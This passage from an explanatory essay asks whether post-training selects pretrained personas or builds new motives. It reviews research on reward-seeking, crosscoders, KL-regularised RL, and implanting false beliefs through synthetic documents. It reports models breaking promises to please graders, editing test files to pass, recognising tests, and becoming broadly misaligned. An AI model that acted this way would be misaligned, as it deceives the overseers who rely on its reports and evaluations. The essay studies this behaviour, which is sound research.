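The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning changes what a model pursues comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The study defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

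Some models reason openly about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a test that asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model returned 4. But models can act on such beliefs without mentioning them, and they may recognize the test. When the researchers stated the preferences of graders and users in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a trap and wrote the code that users supposedly preferred.

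Højmark and colleagues therefore implanted the beliefs through synthetic document finetuning. Their first attempts changed a model's belief about only one authority, and the results were ambiguous. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain way of writing code. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and adopted that style. A model might likewise follow a grader's preference because it takes that preference as a sign of what users want.

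The final design removes this ambiguity by setting two authorities against each other. The experimenters train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers single ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, so neither copy can simply imitate an example. If *G* is the grader, *D* the opposing authority, *f* a feature such as double quotation marks and ¬*f* its opposite, the grader gap is

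Δ = logit *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers ¬*f*) − logit *R*(*G* prefers ¬*f*, *D* prefers *f*)

where *R* is how often the code has feature *f*, and logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The logit keeps the measure from flattening out when a feature is already very common or very rare. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority.

The team used three programming style choices with no right answer, and four authorities: OpenAI's grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. They trained each copy of a model on about 9,200 documents (20 million tokens), split equally between two of these authorities. To check the method, they first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps identified the right authority every time.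 On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They finetuned 36 models per checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average grader gap against each of the three rivals grew over the run. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The grader gap grew clearly on short programming tasks, but the results were mixed on two of the other three main sets, including the most realistic programming exercises.

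The same method gave more worrying results for honesty. In one task, a model needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor that it will never use the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped the two priorities.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
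|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, this is a gap of about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A simple drive to finish tasks can't explain the second figure, because the late checkpoint would then have broken its promise in both conditions. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded broken commitments as a failure, considered whether the grader would pass its work, and then made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

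The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same 87 per cent rate before it had seen any of the documents, so nearly all of its gap comes from the condition in which the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint became more honest in both conditions, and the team suspects that the documents made promise-keeping more salient in general. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the difference between conditions was so much larger late in training.

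Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two further models it had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On one of the style features, the gpt-oss-120b version followed the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 for the original model. For a version of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the average rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss-120b version absorbed its training more strongly.

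The trend over training calls for some caution because it comes from a single run of one model, with only one finetune per setting. Five repeats of one setting, on a smaller model and with an earlier recipe, differed by at most six points, but they shared most of their documents. The trend might also have arisen because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents or recalling them while reasoning. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found none adequate, and the comparatively stable gaps between the other authorities support their conclusion.

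### A new motive or a familiar test-taker

The study shows that reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to its grader, but not that the training built this motive. Pretraining text describes many people who try to satisfy an examiner, such as students who memorise the mark scheme and companies that tidy up before an inspection. A defender of the selection view can say that thousands of graded tasks made this sort of character more probable. Such a character would follow the grader over the leadership or EU law, and would become more dominant as training went on, so it explains the main results about as well as a newly built motive does.

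A comparison with the base model would help, but the earliest checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning. The original gpt-oss-120b can't replace the base model in this comparison because it is fully post-trained, and its lean towards the grader could have come from that training.

Both construction and the persona selection model could explain how the Redwood models changed. Training rewarded them for passing tests, and they learned to edit the tests. They also became more responsive to a grader's taste in programming style, which had nothing to do with editing tests. The persona selection model predicts this spread because someone who edits tests to get a pass is probably the kind of person who cares about marks.

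Seeing what else changed would be more informative. A test-taker character learned from human writing should bring other habits with it, such as worrying about marks or deferring to teachers. If the late checkpoint were more responsive only to automated graders in programming tasks, its reward history would explain more of its behaviour and an inherited character would explain less.

It is also unclear what kind of reward motive the model has. The definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Turner's idea of a reward optimiser is stricter, since such a model must choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. In the promise-breaking test, the dishonest action finishes the task and, in one condition, also pleases the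 grader, so the experiment can't show which the model would choose if it could have only one.

Højmark and colleagues also cite measurements that Anthropic made inside Claude Fable 5. The network represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and this difference grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. A selection theorist would still want to know whether the base model already had this representation but used it less.

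### Features that appear only after post-training

If post-training builds motives, some of what it builds should be missing from the base model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for such additions by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found that fewer than one per cent of features were specific to the chat version.

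They used a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes two models at once. For each feature, it learns one strength, *f*, which varies with the text, and two directions, *d*(base) and *d*(chat). Multiplying each model's directions by the corresponding strengths and adding the results should approximately reproduce that model's activations. If *d*(base) has a length close to zero, the base model apparently does not use the feature. Earlier researchers had counted such features as products of finetuning.

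Minder and colleagues found two ways a crosscoder can make a concept look new when the base model already has it. The standard training method penalises long directions, so when a concept is weak in the base model, the crosscoder may shrink *d*(base) to zero and leave the concept out of its reconstruction of the base model's activations. The crosscoder may also describe the concept in the base model with a different combination of features.

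To detect these errors, they took a feature's chat direction and found the multiple of it, β, that best fitted the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model and compared the two:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally. They also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reproduced and the part it missed, to identify which error had occurred. Most of the 3,176 features that appeared chat-only in the standard crosscoder failed the test.

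A different training method, which keeps only the most active features in each batch and has no penalty on length, largely avoided both errors. It still found features specific to the chat model, and these helped to account for the difference between the two models' predictions. They included features for false information, personal questions and chat formatting, as well as separate refusal features for different reasons to refuse.

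These results rule out the idea that post-training only adjusts the strength of existing features. Some of the new features are less interesting than others, such as those for chat formatting, which the base model had hardly seen. The refusal features are closer to values, but the crosscoder covered only one layer, in the middle of the network. A direction can be new at that layer even if earlier layers compute it from concepts the base model already had. For example, a feature for refusing to help with violence might combine older concepts of violence, requests and saying no.

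### Recombination

On this view, post-training combines concepts and habits of reasoning from pretraining into a motive that no character in the pretraining text had. This would be recombination, as with Pangolin's German, but it would produce something closer to a value. Because the motive's parts come from pretraining, what the model learned there still affects which motives it can learn easily and how they generalise.

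Researchers on both sides hold something like this view. In a footnote to his essay, Turner suggests that training changes a network more easily when the change fits concepts the network already has. For example, if an animal that runs from wolves is frightened by a bear, it can learn to run from large furry animals in general. He connects this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically how a small training step on one example changes a network's output on others. As a network learns, the kernel appears to adapt so that the network more quickly learns behaviour similar to what it has already learned.

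Marks and colleagues also allow for recombination. They cite work by Chen and colleagues that decomposed the persona vector for evil into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all of which were active on pretraining text that illustrated them. A trait built from separable parts could presumably be rebuilt in other proportions. Marks and colleagues also want Claude to have traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with having no lasting memory and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. They recommend writing new characters with these traits into the training data, which suggests they don't expect post-training to assemble these traits reliably on its own.

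Reward-seeking in o3 could be recombination. From pretraining, the model would know what graders are and how people try to please someone with power over them. Reinforcement learning would then teach it that trying to please the grader is rewarded in programming tasks, even when it means breaking a promise. The result does not very closely match either the student in a novel or the robot with its button.

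Recombination can explain almost anything, which is its weakness. Nearly every motive people can describe has parts that appear somewhere in human writing, so a defender can always find them after the fact. To make the position testable, its defenders would have to name a motive's parts before training, then predict that the motive would be harder to train into a model whose pretraining lacked one of them.

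## What each view predicts, and why many results fit both

Like recombination, the selection and construction views are hard to test because, as described so far, they are vague enough to fit most results. Stating them as claims about probabilities makes the disagreement more precise and shows why so many findings fit both.

### Characters as a mixture

Let *x* be a prompt and *y* a possible answer. If a base model can simulate several characters, numbered by *k*, the probability that it gives the answer *y* is

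*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that character *k* would give this answer, and the weight *w*ₖ is the probability that character *k* is speaking. The weights add up to 1. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model this way and points out that the weights depend on the prompt, because a prompt that one character would be much more likely to produce than the others raises that character's weight.

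Suppose a base model has only two characters, an honest critic with a weight of 0.2 and a flatterer with a weight of 0.8. A user asks whether a dull manuscript is ready for a publisher. The critic says no 90 per cent of the time and the flatterer 10 per cent, so the base model says no with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent.

Pure selection changes only the weights. If post-training raised the critic's weight to 0.825, the model would say no 76 per cent of the time. Construction adds a character or rewrites an existing one. It could reach the same 76 per cent with the original weights by making the flatterer say no 72.5 per cent of the time. The model's answers to this prompt could not show which change had happened.

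Under pure selection, the model can't give an answer more often than the character most inclined to give it, whatever weight each character gets. In this example the limit is 90 per cent, so selection alone couldn't produce a post-trained model that says no 99 per cent of the time.

Pure selection should also leave the losing characters intact, so a prompt that calls for the flatterer should still produce the old flatterer. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing a range of characters, and compared their answers before finetuning, after finetuning on harmful data and after finetuning on harmless data. It proposes that harmful finetuning shifts weight between characters and also damages the model's ability to simulate them and keep them distinct. If this is right, even emergent misalignment, the best-known case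 for selection, isn't pure selection. But damaging old characters is different from building a new motive, so the result would give the construction view little support.

A deeper problem is that researchers don't start with a list of the model's characters. Wolf and colleagues note that any language model can be described as a mixture, for instance with one component for each source of its training text. If a selection theorist may use a separate component for every possible text, then any change in the model counts as a change in the mixture weights, and pure selection is true by definition. If a construction theorist allows only one component, any change rewrites it. The dispute has content only if researchers fix the components before post-training begins. They might do this by prompting the base model to play each character on a list and recording its answers.

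### The reward-training formula

The mathematics of reinforcement learning can seem to settle the matter in favour of selection. Developers often reward a model for good answers while penalising it for moving away from the model they started with. Training then tries to find the model π that maximises

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] is the average reward for the model's answers, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)) over the answers that π gives, and is zero only when the two models are the same. The best possible model is

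π\*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*Z*) π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

where *Z* makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole sequences of an agent's actions. Rewriting the reward in terms of π\* turns the objective into β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is at its best when π equals π\*.

So the ideal result of this training is always the original distribution with some answers made more probable and others less, which sounds very much like selection. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues treat the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise describes finetuning on preferences as updating a distribution to fit new evidence.

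But the formula reweights answers, whereas the selection view is about reweighting characters. Putting the mixture into the formula shows the difference:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ (*w*ₖ*Z*ₖ/*Z*) · [*p*ₖ(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)/*Z*ₖ]

where *Z*ₖ is the average of exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) over character *k*'s answers. The part in round brackets is the character's new weight, and the part in square brackets is a new version of the character. Suppose exp(*r*/β) is 9 when the model tells the would-be author no, and 1 when it says yes. The model now says no 76 per cent of the time, as before. The critic's weight has risen from 0.20 to 0.53, which is selection. But the flatterer now says no half the time instead of one time in ten, and the critic 99 per cent of the time, which is rewriting. Even in this tiny example, reward training does some of each.

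The formula also fits far too much. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that, under mild conditions, any model π₂ is the ideal result of reward-training any other model π₁. In the notation used here, the reward that would do it is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π₂(*y* | *x*)/π₁(*y* | *x*)) + *c*(*x*)

where *c*(*x*) can be any function of the prompt. They used this to compare a small Gemma assistant from Google with a small Llama assistant from Meta. They asked what reward would turn the first into the second, using a version of the formula that gives less weight to words neither model would say. For the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, the highest-scoring word was "Freedom", and "Love" came last apart from a piece of formatting. Of course, Meta didn't make Llama by finetuning Gemma. A formula that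 describes this pair as well as it describes a real base model and its assistant can't reveal what post-training did.

The formula is also an ideal that real training only approaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula also requires a reward for each answer, so it doesn't predict how a network will behave on prompts where nobody supplied one. Selection and construction theorists disagree mostly about those prompts.

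### How improbable a value can be and still count as present

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so any base model could produce honest answers, just as it could produce gibberish. To claim that a value was present before alignment training, an experimenter therefore needs a threshold for how probable answers expressing that value must have been.

Whether a value passes depends on its odds before training. Suppose a base model treats a certain value as having odds of 1 to 1,000 against its rivals. Suppose also that each training example is twice as likely to come from someone with this value as from someone with a rival one. By Bayes' rule, each example then doubles the odds. After *n* examples, they are

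odds after training = odds before training × 2ⁿ

If each training example doubles the odds of a value against its rivals, a value that starts at about 1 to 1,000 after pretraining reaches even odds in ten examples, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A value that starts at 1 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ needs 1,000 examples. Each doubling of the odds is one bit, so pretraining left the first value about 10 bits short of even odds and the second 1,000 bits short.

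The second value is hard to regard as present in any useful sense. A program that chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have about a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of writing any particular 60-token passage, and no one would say it already contained that passage. But presence is a matter of degree, with no obvious cutoff between 10 bits and 1,000, and much of the disagreement between the two views may come from people using different thresholds.

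The calculation assumes that the examples are independent, meaning that once we know the speaker's value, one answer gives no further information about the next. Real training sets break this assumption, since a thousand paraphrases of the same dilemma provide little more evidence than one version. If two motives would lead to the same action in every example, no number of examples will change the odds between them.

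*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over more subjects made models more broadly misaligned. The view that training selects values predicts this if examples from different subjects are more independent as evidence about the speaker's character. The view that training builds a motive also predicts it, since more varied examples should build a more general motive.

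The calculation also treats training as Bayesian reasoning, with every example counting once and at the right strength. In practice, a developer can make examples count for more by raising the learning rate or repeating the data. So the numbers 10 and 1,000 illustrate the difference but don't predict how many examples a real model would need.

Still, they show why the 5,000 honest answers in the first section do so little to distinguish the two views. If each example supplied one bit, 5,000 independent examples would be enough for both the value that was 10 bits short and the one that was 1,000 bits short. Testing the model only at the end would show the same success in both cases. Testing it after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples would be more informative.

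We can avoid an arbitrary threshold by comparing two models. If a base model needs 10 bits of training to adopt a value, and an otherwise similar model whose pretraining lacked the value needs 1,000, then pretraining supplied about 990 of the bits. We would still have to decide whether to call the result selection.

### Measuring elicitation in bits

Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, asked how small a change to a model can bring out an ability. They trained small numbers of randomly chosen weights and measured how far this closed the gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent. Even 100 weights is several orders of magnitude fewer than methods like LoRA usually train.

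These counts limit how much the training can have taught the model. A 32-bit weight can hold at most 32 bits of information, so 100 weights can hold at most 3,200. The true figure is probably much lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would give about 200 bits for 100 weights and 20,000 for 10,000. This conversion is rough, because they measured how many facts a whole network can store, and a few weights changed after pretraining may behave differently. But if a change carries only 200 bits, it can distinguish between at most 2²⁰⁰ possible outcomes, so any behavior of the finetuned model that takes more than 200 bits to specify must come partly from the base model.

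Donoway and colleagues suggest their result could help distinguish elicitation from teaching. If training 50 randomly chosen weights could bring out a value, that value would be a good candidate for having been selected rather than built. Needing thousands of weights would be weaker evidence that the value was built, because the random choice might have missed the useful ones.

A later paper counts the bits in the training data instead. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from how surprised a model is by each correct answer just before it trains on it. If the model gave the answer a probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. Excess description length (EDL) adds up the surprise over the *n* training examples and subtracts what the finished model would still find surprising in *n* new ones:

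EDL = Σᵢ (surprise at example *i*) − *n* × (finished model's average surprise at a new example)

Suppose two models train on the same 100 examples. Both begin with 5 bits of surprise per answer and end with 1. The first improves after 10 examples, so its total surprise is 10 × 5 + 90 × 1 = 140 bits, and its EDL is 40. The second improves only after 60 examples, so its total is 340 bits and its EDL is 240. The finished models perform equally well, but the second had to take in six times as much information during training.

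A few examples can supply many bits of information. If only one of 1,000 possible rules predicts the answer in an example, that example rules out the other 999 and supplies about 10 bits. This is how a single demonstration can bring out an ability the model already has. Donoway and colleagues mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be correctly answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". The model can give any of these answers, and one example shows which kind the developer wants. Similarly, a dilemma in which honesty and its rivals lead to very different answers may teach a model more than a hundred prompts for which they lead to nearly the same answer.

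Donoway and colleagues say elicitation and teaching also differ in how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. It falls steadily with elicitation, because the first few examples supply most of what the model needs, but it can rise at first with teaching, because the model doesn't generalise until it has seen enough of the separate pieces. They also describe an experiment in which models learned a skill, such as multiplication, before training on the target task. The target task had previously needed teaching but now needed only elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is fairly strong evidence that a low count reflects earlier knowledge, since the experimenters had supplied that knowledge. *Bits That Count* reports similar patterns across several model families and many tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and following instructions.

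These are tests of ability, where one answer is correct. Researchers could use the same method for values by training on scenarios with two options and scoring only the choice, so that learning the answer format doesn't inflate the count. They would need to keep the training algorithm the same throughout, because EDL depends on it. They would also need to use supervised finetuning, because Donoway and colleagues haven't extended the measure to preference training or reinforcement learning.

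A low bit count is evidence against building a value from scratch, but it doesn't distinguish selection from recombination. Pretraining might have supplied the value itself, or only concepts from which the value was easy to assemble.

### Five measures and their rival explanations

The table lists what each view predicts for five measures. Some entries are judgement calls, because supporters of these views have rarely stated their predictions this precisely.

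| Measure | Selection | Construction | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Few, if they clearly indicate the right character | Many, covering the important kinds of case | Few if the parts are familiar, more if one is missing |
| Transfer to undemonstrated cases | Broad, and brings the character's other traits with it | Mostly to cases that resemble the training examples | To cases that involve the same parts, without a whole character |
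| Dependence on the base model | Strong, even after the same post-training | Weaker as post-training grows | Strong only where base models differ in the parts |
| Direction of relapse | Towards a character the base model favoured | Towards weaker or patchier behaviour, with no new character taking over | The parts remain, but their new order of priority lapses |
| Reuse of internal features | Old features become more or less active | New features govern the choices | Old features work together in new ways |

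**Examples needed.** A model may need few examples to learn a value because the value is simple. For instance, a model could probably learn from a few cases to choose whichever option comes first alphabetically, though hardly any character in human writing follows that rule. Training would have built this value, but so quickly that it would look like selection. A model may also need many examples because the base model strongly favours a competing value, or because the developer set the LoRA rank too low. Researchers therefore need to compare equally simple values, using the same training method for each.

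Selection theorists cite broad transfer more often than any other measure, and both good and bad behaviour can transfer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes work by Joshi and colleagues (2024), who found that finetuning a model on one set of facts can make it more truthful about unrelated facts. They suggest that training moves the model towards a generally truthful persona. But a model could also learn a general habit of checking claims against what it knows, which would not require a persona.

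The form of the training examples can matter as well as their content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared human-written documents with synthetic instruction-response pairs derived from the same content. The synthetic pairs made models broadly misaligned, but the human-written documents did not reliably do so. They conclude that the structure of the responses or their machine-written phrasing plays an important part. If the content had been enough to select a malicious character, the original documents should have had the same effect. A selection theorist can answer that a nasty document is evidence about its author, while a nasty response to an instruction is evidence about the Assistant. Researchers could test this answer by putting the human wording into the response format and checking whether models become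 broadly misaligned.

**Dependence on the base model.** Two base models may end up with different values after the same post-training because they started with different characters. They may also differ because one learns faster, or because the same training step has different effects on different weights. The last two explanations are compatible with the view that training builds values, since what it builds can depend on the starting weights as well as on the training. Comparing Gemma with Llama can't separate the explanations, because the two differ in size and vocabulary as well as in what they learned from pretraining. A fairer test would change only the part of the pretraining text that bears on the value.

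**Direction of relapse.** If a model drifts back to its old behaviour during later training, the old value may have survived alignment training, as the selection view suggests. But weakening a newly built value would also tend to bring back the earlier behaviour. A relapse is more informative if it extends beyond the behaviour that researchers trained. Suppose a base model favours flattering characters, and a developer trains it to be frank about manuscripts. If later training on neutral text brought back its flattery about manuscripts along with the flattering character's other habits, that would fit selection better than if its frankness only became less reliable. The later text may also favour one character, so researchers need to give the original base model the same training and compare the results.

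The best evidence that finetuning reuses internal features comes from experiments that intervene on those features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model's activations before any harmful finetuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout finetuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful finetuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent. So the finetuning seems to depend on something already in the network.

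However, the researchers found these directions in a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The directions therefore existed before the harmful finetuning, but post-training may have created or altered them. In the same study, removing the directions from the weight updates, instead of from the activations, left misalignment almost unchanged at 26.6 per cent. Presumably the network learned changes elsewhere that still acted through the old directions. This would fit recombination at least as well as selection, because the new changes would be controlling an old feature.

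Each measure has a rival explanation, so a pattern across several of them is stronger evidence than any single result. If a value took few bits to learn, brought a recognisable character's unrelated habits with it, and was replaced by another recognisable character when it gave way, the pattern would be hard to explain without selection. A better test would compare two equally simple values, only one of which the pretraining text supports, and then repeat the comparison on a second base model whose pretraining text supports only the other.

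## Implanting beliefs that pretraining does not contain

Experimenters can more easily be sure that a belief was missing from the pretraining text than that a value was. They can invent a scientific discovery and be confident that no web page describes it, whereas they can't search trillions of tokens for every character who cared about honesty. Synthetic document finetuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues described in April 2025, implants such inventions in a model as beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method and tests how closely an implanted belief resembles one learned in pretraining.

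### Writing an invented world into a model

The experimenter begins with a description of a world in which the false claim is true. In one such description, several paragraphs long, traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. The description included the name of the researcher who had discovered this in 2018, a mechanism in the brain, and a Swiss hedge fund credited with better predictions. Such detail makes the claim easier to believe and settles questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, either the length of the year would change or something would have to keep it the same, and the description can specify which.

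Another language model then turns the description into documents. It lists types of document that might exist in the world described, such as news articles and textbooks, and proposes specific examples of each. It then writes the documents and revises them after a round of criticism. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim. Generating these 20 million tokens cost roughly $80.

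The model trains on these documents as ordinary text, with no user or assistant in them. The team mixed in 40,000 real web pages and started each synthetic document with a short tag, which the model saw but did not learn to produce. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim when it wasn't relevant. For example, after learning a false history of a drug for motor neurone disease, it could mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy.

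Most of the experiments used rank-64 LoRA on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been post-trained. At rank 1, a single pass through the documents worked much less well, but ten passes restored the belief.

### Testing how deep a belief goes

A model that repeats a claim when asked about it may have learned little more than its wording. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested 24 false claims in three ways. They compared synthetic documents with a persuasive system prompt, chosen as the best of 20, and with AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly to link a subject to a new fact.

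Some tests required the model to use the claim in reasoning about something else. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the team asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the invented world or the real one, and the team discarded ambiguous answers. Models used most claims in this kind of reasoning when the claims came from the documents or the system prompts, but mostly failed to when they came from direct editing. A model that had learned the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents gave the same answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

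Other tests challenged the belief directly. The team told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage supporting the claim, and had it argue with Claude 4 Sonnet for four turns. Models that had the claim only from a system prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on documents kept most of their claims and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented world. Reasoning before answering made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which was trained to do this, changed its mind while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one response, it recalled that people commonly advise 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

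When a search tool returned a full account of the truth, the models' belief in the false claim fell substantially. But a full account of the falsehood from the same tool misled the original model about as badly. Models give a lot of weight to whatever a search returns, so the drop doesn't show that the belief was shallow.

The remaining tests looked at activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates the probability that a statement is true from the network's activations *h* on its last token:

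*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

The probe learns its direction *w* and offset *b* from ordinary true and false statements. When the team applied such a probe to the implanted claims, it usually labelled the false version true and the real version false. But it did the same for models that had the claim only from a system prompt, and those models dropped the claim under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

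A stricter test let the probe learn from implanted falsehoods. The team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model and also used 20 facts the model had already learned. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every topic. If a single direction in the activations separated implanted falsehoods from truths in general, the probe should have found it. The probe caught most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

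### Claims that are absent and claims that are contradicted

How well a claim took depended heavily on how plausible it was.

| Kind of claim | Example | What happened after document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Belief mostly survived challenge, and the strict probe missed every case |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Belief mostly survived challenge, and the strict probe missed three of five |
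| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Belief mostly survived challenge, but the strict probe detected it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Belief was often fragile, and the strict probe detected it |

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict these results before training. They measured how much probability the original model gave to the false version of each claim when choosing between it and the true one. That probability accounted for around 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well. Implausible claims also needed more text. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but for egregious claims it kept growing beyond that. For one egregious claim, belief was 80 per cent after training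 on 40,000 different documents, but 50 per cent after the same number of training steps on 2,000 repeated documents.

The pattern fits the calculation in the previous section, in which a hypothesis with worse starting odds needs more evidence. So the model's state before this training matters, as it should on the selection view. However, someone who thinks training builds beliefs would also expect beliefs that conflict with the network's existing predictions to be harder to build. The original model had also been through post-training, so its starting odds don't come only from pretraining.

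The table shows that a claim can be new to the model without being hard to implant. The pretraining text ended before the date of Indonesia's supposed withdrawal, so it could not have reported the event, yet training implanted claims of this kind very successfully. A false law of gravity was hard to implant because every physics textbook contradicts it. The later events were easy cases, however. The team picked real events that were surprising, so the false version was often that nothing unusual had happened, which the original model already leaned towards believing.

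Experiments on values face the same complication. A motive that no character in the pretraining text had may only be unfamiliar, or it may conflict with motives that nearly every character had. If it is hard to train a model to enjoy cruelty to its users, that conflict could be the reason, and the experiment would reveal little about whether training can install an unfamiliar motive without such a conflict.

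### What the documents need, and what the model ignores

Slocum and colleagues found that the realism of the documents mattered little. Starting from a set of poor documents, they got large improvements by making them more consistent with the description of the invented world and more direct in stating the claim. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

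The team also varied the number of different instructions used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Greater variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it made models much better at using the claim in distant reasoning.

That result favours construction, or at least recombination. If the model already had a picture of the invented world and training only made it more probable, paraphrases of the main claim should have been enough to teach it most of the implications. Instead, the model used the claim more widely when the documents had connected it to more subjects. The model did already know the parts, though. One that had never read about traders or Fibonacci ratios would presumably have needed far more than 20 million tokens to learn how the two were supposed to be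 related.

Warnings also did surprisingly little to prevent models from adopting false beliefs. In one experiment, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and had been inserted to make models believe something false. A longer version identified which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. A line calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" did no better. Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice and recognised the contents as false.

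A likely reason is that pretraining-style training rewards the model for predicting the next token, and learning the false claim helps it predict the rest of the document whether or not the first line labels the claim false. This is a problem for the view that training is Bayesian reasoning about the world, because a rational reader would discount a document labeled as false. It also matters to experimenters who want to use documents to discourage a motive, since a document that describes the motive at length and then rejects it might still teach it. However, the notices here applied to whole documents, and a model may respond differently when every sentence denies the claim.

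### Beliefs supplied by the prompt

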